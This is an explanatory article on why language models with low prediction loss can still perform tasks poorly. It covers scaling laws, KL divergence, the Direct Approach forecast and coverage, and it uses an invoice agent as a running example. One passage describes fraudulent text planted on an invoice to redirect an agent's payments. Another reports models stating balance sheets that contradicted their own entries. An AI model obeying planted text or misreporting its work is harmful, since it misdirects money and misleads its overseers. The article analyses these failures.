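# Why models that predict text well can still perform tasks poorly: distribution shift, adversarial framing and open-ended work

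## Prediction loss, tasks and the terms used to compare them

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Repeatedly sampling from these probabilities produces sentences, program code or instructions to other software. Developers build the model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it gives high probability to the text that actually follows in a very large collection of documents. Researchers can measure prediction quality to several decimal places, but this doesn't measure how well the model performs a task, such as settling a firm's supplier accounts. Prediction and task performance usually improve together, but a model that predicts text well can still perform a task poorly when the inputs change, when a prompt misleads it, when the task is long, or when nobody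 has defined success.

### Tokens and the prediction loss

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed list. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "reconciliation" may take two or three. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every token on the list, given all the tokens so far. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

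The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 costs nothing, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.61. Suppose a document reads "The invoice was paid in full", each word is one token, and a model has already received the first three:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Penalty in nats |
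|---|---|---|
| paid | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| in | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| full | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The penalties add up to 2.303 nats, or an average of 0.768 per token. This average is the prediction loss, technically called cross-entropy. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how the loss changes with model size, also measures it in nats, typically averaged over the tokens in a passage. Raising the constant *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 2.15. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. If the model had given "paid" a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.5, the loss would have been 2.303 and the perplexity 10.

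### Entropy and the model's own error

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because earlier words do not fix later ones. An invoice may turn out to be paid, disputed or late, and the sentence so far may give no clue which. Write p for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's. The loss then splits into two parts, as Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, set out:

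H(p, q) = H(p) + D_KL(p‖q), where D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy, the uncertainty in the text itself. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. Barnett and Besiroglu use KL divergence to estimate how much text a judge would need to distinguish a model's output from a person's.

Suppose the true probabilities of the next word after "The invoice was" are 1/2 for "paid", 1/4 for "disputed" and 1/4 for "late", and a poorly trained model assigns them 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The entropy is 1.04 nats and the KL divergence is 0.17 nats, so the expected loss is 1.21 nats. Only the KL divergence measures the model's error, and better training could remove it. The entropy would remain because it depends on invoices and the people who write about them, not on the model.

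This makes it easier to compare two models than to judge one alone. If both process the same text in the same tokens, the entropy cancels, and the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that one model's KL divergence generally cannot be estimated directly, because it depends on the unknown true probabilities. The cross-entropy can be estimated from the actual text and the model's output alone, and it is an upper bound on the KL divergence.

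### How the loss falls with scale

An indirect estimate of the split comes from training many models of different sizes and looking for the level towards which their losses fall. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with a formula now known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built to test their conclusions:

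L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the entropy of natural text. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however well the model is trained, and it shrinks as N grows. The last term is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

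Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Putting those numbers into the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats, and roughly an eighth of that would be the model's own error. Further improvement takes increasingly large increases in parameters or data. For example, ten times as many parameters divide the second term by only about 2.2.

Small differences in loss can still matter a good deal. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same amount of computation as Chinchilla, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of about 1.99 nats, less than 0.06 above Chinchilla's. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests, including a gain of more than 7% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Loss is therefore informative about ability, but the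 formula has no term for a task and cannot show which abilities a given drop in loss will bring.

The formula's constants are less reliable than its general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, estimated β at 0.37 and found a significantly different E. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the fit hardly changed under three ways of counting the models' parameters. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs and found alternative constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit but implied amounts of computation 14 to 146 times apart for the same loss. A rival formula in *Skaling* (2026) gives smaller errors than the basic Chinchilla form, both within the range of the fitted runs and beyond it.

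This directly affects the split between entropy and error, because E is estimated from the fit. If the true entropy were 1.80 nats rather than the fitted 1.69, Chinchilla's loss would stay the same, but its estimated error would fall from 0.25 to 0.14. A claim that a model is close to perfect prediction therefore depends partly on a guess about the entropy.

### What a task adds

A prediction loss can be computed from a text and a model alone, but specifying a task requires a goal, a criterion of success and a distribution of inputs (which cases may come up, and how often). A task also usually involves a sequence of actions.

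When a firm reconciles its supplier invoices, the goal is to pay what it owes, once, to the right party. A success criterion might be that every invoice agrees with its purchase order and delivery record to within 2%, and that every exception reaches a person. The inputs are whatever the suppliers send. The actions include opening a file, extracting the amount, looking up the order, recording an entry and flagging a mismatch. Commercial systems already do this kind of work. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders using tolerances, earlier invoices and customer-specific rules. In an invoice workflow from *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), the total and vendor name that a model extracts determine where the invoice goes next and what the database records. The workflow's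 designers put duplicate checks and conditional manual review between extraction and recording.

A model alone takes in text, puts out text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act in a loop, in which the model proposes an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The surrounding software is the harness, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but here "harness" includes them. The horizon of a task is its length, measured in steps or in the time a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon uses the second measure and is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate.

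Any test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the harness can account for much of the score. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had models build agents for businesses, including one that checked supplier invoices against contracts and company policy. The invoice agents that GPT-5.5 built scored at most 11% when it worked in the researchers' harness and 81% when it worked in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Claude Opus 5 did better in the researchers' harness, where the agents it built scored 97%, than in Anthropic's Claude Code, where they scored 82%. The harnesses had different budgets, and each score is the lowest of three attempts at building the agent, so one bad attempt can lower it sharply. Even so, nobody could infer such differences from the model's prediction loss.

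Prediction loss and task scores also measure different things. Anthropic separates the transcript, the record of everything an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the world it acted on. A booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Prediction loss measures only how probable a text is, and "Invoice 4471 reconciled" is a very probable line in an accounts log whether or not anyone has reconciled the invoice.

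### Post-training

Training on next-token prediction, called pretraining, produces a model that continues documents. Given the question "Which of these invoices are unpaid?", it might continue with a second question, because documents often contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further, in a stage called post-training. They may have the model imitate worked examples of good answers, or collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and make the preferred kind more probable. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can depend on the outcome of a whole task, so post-training can target task success, which prediction loss does not measure.

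The models people use in late 2026 are post-trained, so evidence about raw text predictors is not enough to show how current systems behave. That also depends on how much of the gap between prediction and performance remains after post-training. Post-training a better predictor does not guarantee a better final model, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which it did not produce one. They explain this by coverage, which measures how rarely a model gives a good response far less probability than the training data does.

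Some of the gap clearly remained when *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six post-trained models on accounting work. The models received bundles of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts, with irrelevant documents mixed in, and had to produce accounting entries and a final balance sheet. The best model reported an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. When ordinary software added up DeepSeek Chat's entries, the resulting balance sheet was right 47% of the time, but the one the model itself reported was right only 7% of the time. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so the 46% should not be taken as a limit on current systems.

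### Four conditions that can spoil the invoice agent's work

Suppose the agent has passed a trial on last year's invoices, and the firm then takes on suppliers in Brazil. Their invoices use a different layout and write one thousand two hundred and fifty as "1.250,00". Some of the files are credit notes, which reduce what the firm owes. A competent clerk would adapt within a morning because the job is the same, but the agent may record 1.25 or pay a credit note. The change in inputs is called distribution shift, which means that the inputs in use differ from those on which the model trained or on which the firm tested it.

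Misleading prompts change the wording around a task but not the task itself. For example, a fraudster might write on an otherwise ordinary invoice that the supplier's bank details have changed and that finance has approved the new account. Or a manager might write, in good faith, that the whole batch has been checked and only needs confirming. If an agent fails with the extra wording but handles the same invoice correctly without it, the wording caused the failure. Such wording is called adversarial framing when someone chose it, or an automated search found it, because it makes the model fail. Well-meant messages can also cause failures. When Tumpati and colleagues used software to show models where their reported totals disagreed with their own entries, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. But smaller models' detection of contradictory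 documents fell by 13 to 52 points. One plausible explanation is that a message about making the totals agree pushed those models to reconcile documents that could not be reconciled.

Long tasks can go wrong even when every document is familiar and every instruction is honest. Suppose the agent has 400 invoices to process, and on the twelfth it assigns a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names. Later invoices from both suppliers then fail to match the agent's records, and because it relies on those records, it may change entries that were right. Anthropic notes that mistakes can propagate and compound when an agent works over many turns. A trial on single invoices would not have shown this, because each one would have started with accurate records.

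The last condition is a missing success criterion. The finance director asks the agent to "sort out the supplier accounts" without saying what discrepancy is acceptable, whether old disputes count, or when to stop. Depending on how large a discrepancy it accepts, the agent could match every invoice or flag every invoice. *AppSci-Bench* tests a mild version of this problem. A simulated business user gives each model a broad description of the job and reveals the specifics only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, obtained about 65% of the requirements. A good enough question would have brought out the rest, whereas in open-ended work there may be no rule to find until somebody decides what the firm wants.

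## The argument that good prediction implies competence

If prediction and performance usually improve together, a low enough loss might guarantee that a model is competent. Barnett and Besiroglu, of the AI research institute Epoch, made the most explicit case for this in early 2023. They wanted to forecast how much computation it would take to train a model that could do skilled work such as scientific research. A scaling law could predict the model's loss, but nobody can tell from a loss of 1.8 nats whether a model could write a sound paper. Their method, which Barnett named the Direct Approach, converts the loss into a length of text over which a reader could not tell the model's writing from a person's.

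### From imitation to competence

The method assumes that if no judge can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as good at the work as the expert. Barnett explains why in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the post that introduced the method to a wider audience. Any defect in the model's competence would make its output differ from the human text, and a judge could use that difference to identify the model. Programming is one of the paper's examples. If a model writes long, new code bases that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they compile into working software, it has learnt to program, at least in a functional sense.

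A model that fails the imitation test may still be competent. For example, a program can play Go very well and be easy to recognise as a machine.

Real models are never perfectly indistinguishable from people, so Barnett and Besiroglu measure a model's k-performance, the average number of samples a judge needs to distinguish it reliably from a human expert at the same task. A sample is one token in text and could be one move in chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to recognise a chess program, and nearly all games end sooner, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

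### How a judge reaches a verdict

Suppose a judge reads a stream of text token by token and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. An ideal judge knows the human probabilities p and the model's probabilities q for every token. Starting from even odds, the judge adds ln[q(x)/p(x)] to a running total after each token x. The total rises if the model was more likely than a person to write that token, and falls if it was less likely. A judge who wants 90% confidence names the model when the total reaches ln 9, or 2.20, because the odds are then nine to one that the model is the author, and names the person when it reaches −2.20.

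In the earlier example of "The invoice was", the true probabilities of "paid", "disputed" and "late" were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the poorly trained model's were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the model produces a series of these sentences, each "late" adds 0.69 to the judge's total, each "paid" subtracts 0.69, and "disputed" changes nothing. To identify the model, the judge must see "late" four more times than "paid", and a verdict takes about 14 sentences on average. The total rises by an average of 0.17 nats per sentence, which is the KL divergence calculated earlier for this example.

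Barnett and Besiroglu derive the expected number of samples from the theory of sequential tests that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. With even starting odds and the same confidence γ required for either verdict, their result simplifies to:

k ≈ (2γ − 1) ln[γ/(1 − γ)] / D

D is the KL divergence per token. At 90% confidence the numerator is 0.8 × 2.20, or 1.76 nats. The formula gives only 10 sentences for the invoice example because it assumes that the total stops exactly at the boundary, while the total in that example moves in large steps and overshoots. With a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, an ideal judge needs about 35 tokens, and halving the divergence doubles that number.

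Human judges don't know these probabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs the ideal judge's evidence multiplied by a constant, which they call the slowdown factor. They suggest picturing a person who either updates too little on every token or notices only a fraction of the telling details. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal would need about 1,760 tokens at 0.05 nats per token. The table gives the expected number of tokens at 90% confidence for three divergences, the largest of which is roughly Chinchilla's estimated error.

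| KL divergence (nats per token) | Ideal judge | 10 times slower | 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 | 70 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 350 | 1,760 |
| 0.01 | 176 | 1,760 | 8,790 |

The slowdown factor matters as much to the answer as the divergence, and it's largely a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure of its source, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. Epoch AI instead took the values for its later forecasting tool, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from an internal poll. The median estimate was 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch acknowledged having no reliable data on trained judges.

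*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) roughly estimates how much more slowly people gather evidence than an ideal judge. It uses an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they were talking to a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 60 to 70% of games after some 30 to 50 tokens, which implies 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, an ideal judge would have gained about 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, which puts the slowdown at a factor of 5 to 14. But the game used several models, GPT-4's training computation is itself an outside estimate, and the players could ask questions, which the judge in the theory cannot do.

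A constant factor may also be the wrong description of human judgement. Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that people could notice their own slowness and correct for it. If a judge counted every piece of evidence at a fiftieth of its value, the true odds would be 9^50 to 1 by the time the judge felt 90% sure. A judge who claimed 90% confidence and was almost always right would soon learn to answer earlier. Sempere thought it more likely that people have an error rate, meaning they sometimes take evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

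### The loss measures only one direction of the divergence

The D in the formula depends on who wrote the text. Evidence builds up at an average of D_KL(p‖q) per token on human text, but at D_KL(q‖p) on the model's output, because the average is then over what the model writes. Barnett and Besiroglu's equations contain both quantities, but the prediction loss gives only D_KL(p‖q), since developers compute it on human text. Judging whether the model's own work would pass for an expert's requires D_KL(q‖p). Both equal 0.17 in the invoice example only because of the numbers chosen.

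In general, the two divergences can differ greatly. Suppose a model's probabilities are proportional to the human ones, except that at every step it reserves 1% for tokens that no person would write there. It gives each token of human text 99% of the correct probability, so D_KL(p‖q) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. D_KL(q‖p), which is measured on the model's own output, is infinite because the impossible tokens contribute a term of 0.01 × ln(0.01/0).

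From the loss alone, the formula estimates that an ideal judge would need about 176 tokens to recognise the model's text, and that a judge 50 times slower would need 8,790. In fact, the model produces an impossible string about every 100 tokens, and the first one is enough to identify it. If that string were an obvious error, such as an invoice dated 31 February, the slower judge would need hardly any longer than the ideal one. Sempere raised a similar problem when he asked about models that are nearly indistinguishable from people except for rare but obvious signs, such as malformed hands in generated pictures. The formula assumes that the slowdown is constant and that the evidence is exactly at the decision boundary when the judge stops, and neither assumption fits such a model.

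Very little is strictly impossible in human text, but the two divergences still differ when the strings are only very rare. If people wrote those same strings once in every million tokens, D_KL(p‖q) would still be 0.01, while D_KL(q‖p) would be about 0.08.

The loss does limit how much impossible text a model can produce. If a model gives such text a total probability m, its loss on human text exceeds the entropy by at least −ln(1 − m) nats, so an excess of 0.01 nats allows at most 1%. For a whole document, the limit depends on the excess summed over all its tokens. To guarantee from the loss alone that no more than one 1,000-token report in twenty contains anything impossible, the summed excess must stay below about 0.05 nats, or 0.00005 nats per token. Chinchilla's estimated excess per token is nearly 5,000 times that. Real models may do far better than this worst case, but confirming it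 requires examining their output.

Liu writes out both directions and assumes they are approximately equal once the model is close enough to the human. Barnett and Besiroglu's step from the scaling law to k-performance needs the same assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a model whose errors are small everywhere, but a low loss does not establish that a model's errors are small everywhere.

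### Which inputs, which judge and which texts

Even if both divergences were small, the result would cover only text drawn from the distribution used to measure them. Rare inputs contribute little to the average divergence. A firm that gives a model its supplier invoices chooses those inputs for its own reasons, so they may be nothing like a random sample of the training text.

The judge in the argument also cannot choose what the model writes about. In the game Alan Turing proposed in 1950, the judge asks questions. Liu notes that the Direct Approach simplifies this to a judge who receives a single stream of text. A judge who could choose the prompts would try the ones most likely to expose a difference, and might need only one if the model fails badly on a certain kind of question. A model can therefore have a long k-performance on ordinary text and still fail quickly under questioning.

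The human text also has to display the skill. A ledger records that somebody corrected an entry, but rarely the phone call to the supplier that showed it was wrong. A model could imitate ledgers perfectly without learning when to make the call. One commenter on Barnett's post made this point about science, which depends on checking ideas against the world. Barnett agreed, saying that his main aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and that it was questionable to assume transformative AI would follow. Human text also contains mistakes, so a perfect imitator of all the code on GitHub would write bugs as often as the people who wrote that code.

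Another commenter objected that significant new papers go beyond all earlier ones, so a model that matched the existing literature might only be good at restating it. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write novel poetry, and that he wanted to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not how hard it is to copy a distribution exactly. His view of what models learn is plausible, but the mathematics concerns copying a distribution, so it doesn't support a claim about thinking reliably.

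A single average loss also covers very different kinds of text. If a developer has already used every available scientific paper, training on more text of other kinds could lower the average loss without making the model better at science. Barnett acknowledged that he used the Chinchilla constants, which come from general text, because he had no scaling data for scientific text.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat text as a stationary ergodic process so that they can apply the sequential test to language. "Stationary" means the probabilities don't depend on where in the stream the reader starts, and "ergodic" means one long enough sample is representative of the whole. They concede that real language is neither, since a word may depend on text arbitrarily far back. Sempere found the approximation reasonable but wondered whether it would hold for texts that contain new discoveries.

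### People predict worse and write better

One objection is that models already predicted tokens better than people when the paper appeared. A commenter asked Barnett why any level of loss should indicate human reasoning if people are probably worse at prediction than any GPT model.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that support this comparison. In the first, 60 people guessed the next token in passages from the web and saw the right answer after each guess. They averaged 29% correct across 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 got 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. Practice helped little. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain part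 of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

The share of correct guesses ignores the rest of the probability distribution, so the second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for some 50,000 possible tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people passages with two candidates for the next token. One was the real token, and the other was usually drawn from the smallest version of GPT-2. Participants rated how likely it was that a given candidate was the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people's perplexity was higher than this 117-million-parameter model's. The estimate is imprecise, because participants could choose only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring hard to follow. People who are bad at stating probabilities would also score badly even if they knew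 the language well.

Yet people wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a predictor must assign the right probability to every plausible continuation, including rare names and facts that few readers would know, while a writer needs only one reasonable continuation at each point. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model that beats people at prediction may still plan poorly, and that its advantage may come partly from storing more general knowledge than a person can.

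Barnett answered that his approach compares the model's writing with human writing and has almost nothing to do with people's ability to predict tokens. That is a good answer to the objection as stated, and it corrects his own earlier method. In 2021 he had extrapolated language models' perplexity to the point where it would match estimates of human perplexity. If Shlegeris and colleagues are right, a small model from 2019 had already passed the human level by that standard.

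But the objection also exposes the weak step in the newer method. A model can assign high probability to human text and still generate passages that no person would write, because its loss directly penalizes only the failure to cover human text. People can fail in the opposite way, giving too little probability to what others write while still producing entirely human text. These two failures correspond to the two directions of KL divergence.

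### An upper bound on compute

Barnett and Besiroglu claim only an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level performance on a task. If a given amount of computation would produce a model that experts cannot distinguish from another expert, competence requires no more than that amount. It may require much less, because imitating every detail of human text is harder than doing the work well. Sempere, who called the approach elegant and recommended publication, described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The main condition is that the scaling law holds far beyond the models used to fit it.

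Epoch AI puts a typical scientific paper at 5,600 tokens. The divergence would have to be about 0.016 nats, a sixteenth of Chinchilla's, for a judge 50 times slower than the ideal to need that many tokens. Liu's rule of thumb, which follows from the Chinchilla law, is that halving the divergence takes about 100 times the computation. Reaching a sixteenth takes four halvings, and therefore 100 million times Chinchilla's computation, or roughly 6 × 10^31 arithmetic operations. Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI was 10^30 to 10^35 operations with the algorithms of 2022, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound. Transformative AI here means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

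The authors wrote that nobody had yet tested the method empirically and that its results called for caution. Beyond the scaling law itself, they thought the largest uncertainty was the k-performance that a task requires, for which they often had only intuition. To reduce it, they suggested calculating the bound for noughts and crosses, chess and Go and comparing it with the computation that those games had actually taken. Barnett thought the approach would most likely turn out useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he still considered it better than the existing models.

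Later users of the method reached very different conclusions. Epoch's interactive model combined the bound with projections of better algorithms, cheaper hardware and rising investment, and lowered the requirement because a bound is not a central estimate. Its median date for transformative AI was 2029. Liu held algorithms and prices fixed, calculated that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of world economic output, and concluded that the first general AI would be something other than a scaled-up text predictor.

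In May 2024, Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reported that the median date in Epoch's model moved later by a few decades when researchers changed the slowdown factor and the required k-performance in ways that seemed reasonable to them. The forecast moved earlier when they used a slightly different version of the model and replaced the original Chinchilla constants with those from Epoch's replication of the scaling law. A method this sensitive to a slowdown factor taken from a poll and a disputed curve fit cannot support a precise claim about when models will be competent.

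More recent work avoids converting loss to competence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares training computation directly with time horizon within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. The relationship between the logarithms of the two was roughly linear and the same in both families. Unlike the Direct Approach, this method doesn't try to show why lower loss must bring competence, but it relies on tasks that models actually completed instead of on an imagined judge.

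## Why a low average loss can hide failures on a task

The prediction loss gives every token the same weight, but some tokens matter far more than others. Suppose an invoice agent writes a 1,000-token note on a disputed bill, and the note is useless unless one token, the supplier's name, is right. The model has learnt the firm's house style perfectly but gives the right name a probability of only 0.01. The loss on that token is 4.61 nats, which adds less than 0.005 nats to the average over 1,000 tokens.

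Model B gives the right name a probability of 0.99. At 29 other places, it splits its probability evenly between two equally good wordings, such as "so" and "therefore", though the firm always uses the same one. Each of those places adds 0.69 nats to the total loss, and together they raise the average by 0.02 nats. If the models are otherwise identical, A's average loss is about 0.015 nats lower than B's, even though A names the wrong supplier 99 times in 100, compared with once in 100 for B.

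Averaging dilutes the decisive error, and the dilution grows with length. In a 10,000-token report, the same mistake would add less than 0.0005 nats.

### A proof about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that a broad class of models must make errors that the average loss hides. In their task, the model receives a string of bits, such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and must copy the string exactly. The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, with "compact" position embeddings. Position embeddings encode each token's position in the text, and most kinds in common use are compact. The proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token and that no probability falls below some tiny minimum.

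Suppose a model copies a string correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability safely above one half. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that such a model responds almost identically to two inputs of equal length if they end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. Flipping one bit in a long enough string changes a small enough fraction, so the model produces the same output as before, which is now an incorrect copy.

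The model's loss on the wrong bit is large, but averaging divides it by the length of the string. If the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the error adds 0.43 nats per bit to the average loss on a 16-bit string and 0.0007 on a 10,000-bit string. When the model copies the original string with certainty, its average loss on the string it gets wrong approaches zero as the length grows. Averaging also shrinks the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the parameters, so further training on such strings does little to correct the error.

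Veličković and colleagues tested this on strings of 0s and on the same strings with a 1 at the end. They used a small Transformer trained on up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose language model. In both models, the losses on the two kinds of string converged as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

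The theorem proves that failing strings exist, but not that they are common among the inputs people use. An agent could also use a tool to copy a long account number. And the loss in the theorem is calculated with the model's own output so far as context, whereas ordinary evaluation supplies the correct text. In practice, the result is a reason for caution about long inputs in which one small detail matters. One remedy is to average the loss over far fewer tokens, as the LongPPL measure does.

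### Confidence can outweigh accuracy

Dilution is not the only problem, because the loss also combines accuracy with confidence. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, is right on a share *a* of them, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability *c*. Its loss is then:

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Probability given to the chosen answer | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
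| 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 85% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

A developer who picked the model with the lowest loss would get the least accurate of the three. At a confidence of 0.99, a model needs an accuracy of about 89% to match the loss of the model that is right 80% of the time. The high loss is still useful to a firm that uses the probabilities to decide which invoices a person should check, because the firm has good reason to avoid a model that is 99% sure and wrong 15% of the time.

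Real models vary in confidence from one question to the next, so Veličković and colleagues also examined an actual training run. They trained a Transformer to determine whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of familiar length, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have worked well. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the highest losses. The researchers chose this task because Transformers are known to perform poorly on it at unfamiliar lengths, so the result shows that this mismatch can occur but doesn't establish how common it is.

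### Coverage

A model that fails on its first attempt may still succeed within 100 attempts, and the average loss doesn't show whether it will. In best-of-N sampling, the model produces N responses to a prompt, and a scoring program or another model selects the best. If the scorer always recognises a right answer, the method succeeds whenever at least one of the N responses is right, so its success rate equals pass@N.

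*The Coverage Principle* relates this success rate to a quantity called the coverage profile. Let p be the distribution of whole responses in the training data and q the model's distribution. For a prompt x and a response y drawn from p:

Cov_N = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ]

Cov_N is the share of responses in the data whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability in the data. Despite the name, a high Cov_N means poor coverage. Suppose a certain correct solution makes up one in five of the data's responses to a prompt, but the model would write it once in 1,000 attempts. The solution is 200 times less likely under the model than in the data, so it counts toward Cov_N at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000.

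KL divergence is the average of ln(p/q), while Cov_N measures how often ln(p/q) reaches ln N. Two models can have the same average but very different tails. For example, one might be slightly wrong about every response, while the other is nearly perfect on most responses and very wrong on a few.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N to work. For example, if a model neglects 5% of the responses of an expert it should match, at N = 100, about 920 attempts bring its success rate to within six percentage points of the expert's. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how rare correct responses are in the training data. If only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, any share that the model neglects can count ten times as much.

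Good coverage is also necessary, in the sense that every model has some task on which best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof constructs this task by rewarding only the responses to which the model gives too little probability. The shortfall may be smaller on a real task with many acceptable answers.

A low KL divergence does guarantee good coverage, through the inequality

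Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e), for N > e

but KL here is the divergence for the whole response, summed over its tokens. If that sum is 0.1 nats, the model neglects at most 2.8% of responses at N = 100. Over a 1,000-token response, however, Chinchilla's estimated error would add up to 250 nats, and the bound would then allow the model to neglect everything until N exceeded e^251. Chen and colleagues also construct a pair of distributions that nearly reaches the limit, so no much stronger inequality can hold in general.

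### A graph search in which KL improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues trained a small Transformer to find paths through graphs to test whether the two measures diverge in practice. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between a start and a finish. In six of the layers, only one node led onward. In each of the other two, one even-numbered node and one odd-numbered node led onward, so there were four valid paths. The training data showed one of these paths for each graph. That path followed one rule about odd and even numbers in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Which rule applied depended on a feature of the graph that was too complicated for the model to learn.

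A model in this position cannot satisfy both rules. The KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph equally well. After that, the model lowered its average loss by moving probability towards the common rule, and its coverage of the rarer graphs got worse.

In a simplified case, the model divides all its probability between two paths, one for each rule. It can split the probability evenly, or it can minimize the average loss by giving 0.9 to the common rule's path and 0.1 to the other.

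| | Even split | 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence in nats | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Success on one attempt | 50% | 82% |
| Success within eight attempts | 99.6% | 95.7% |
| Success within eight attempts on the rarer graphs | 99.6% | 57% |

The better predictor is the better choice for one attempt but the worse choice for eight. Consistent with this, KL and coverage predicted best-of-N results about equally well for small N in the experiment, but coverage predicted them better for large N.

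Coverage, like KL divergence, depends on the unknown p, so Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between checkpoints instead. For each checkpoint, the developer counts how often each other checkpoint gives a held-out response at least N times as much probability, then selects the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this procedure found better checkpoints for best-of-N than choosing the lowest KL did.

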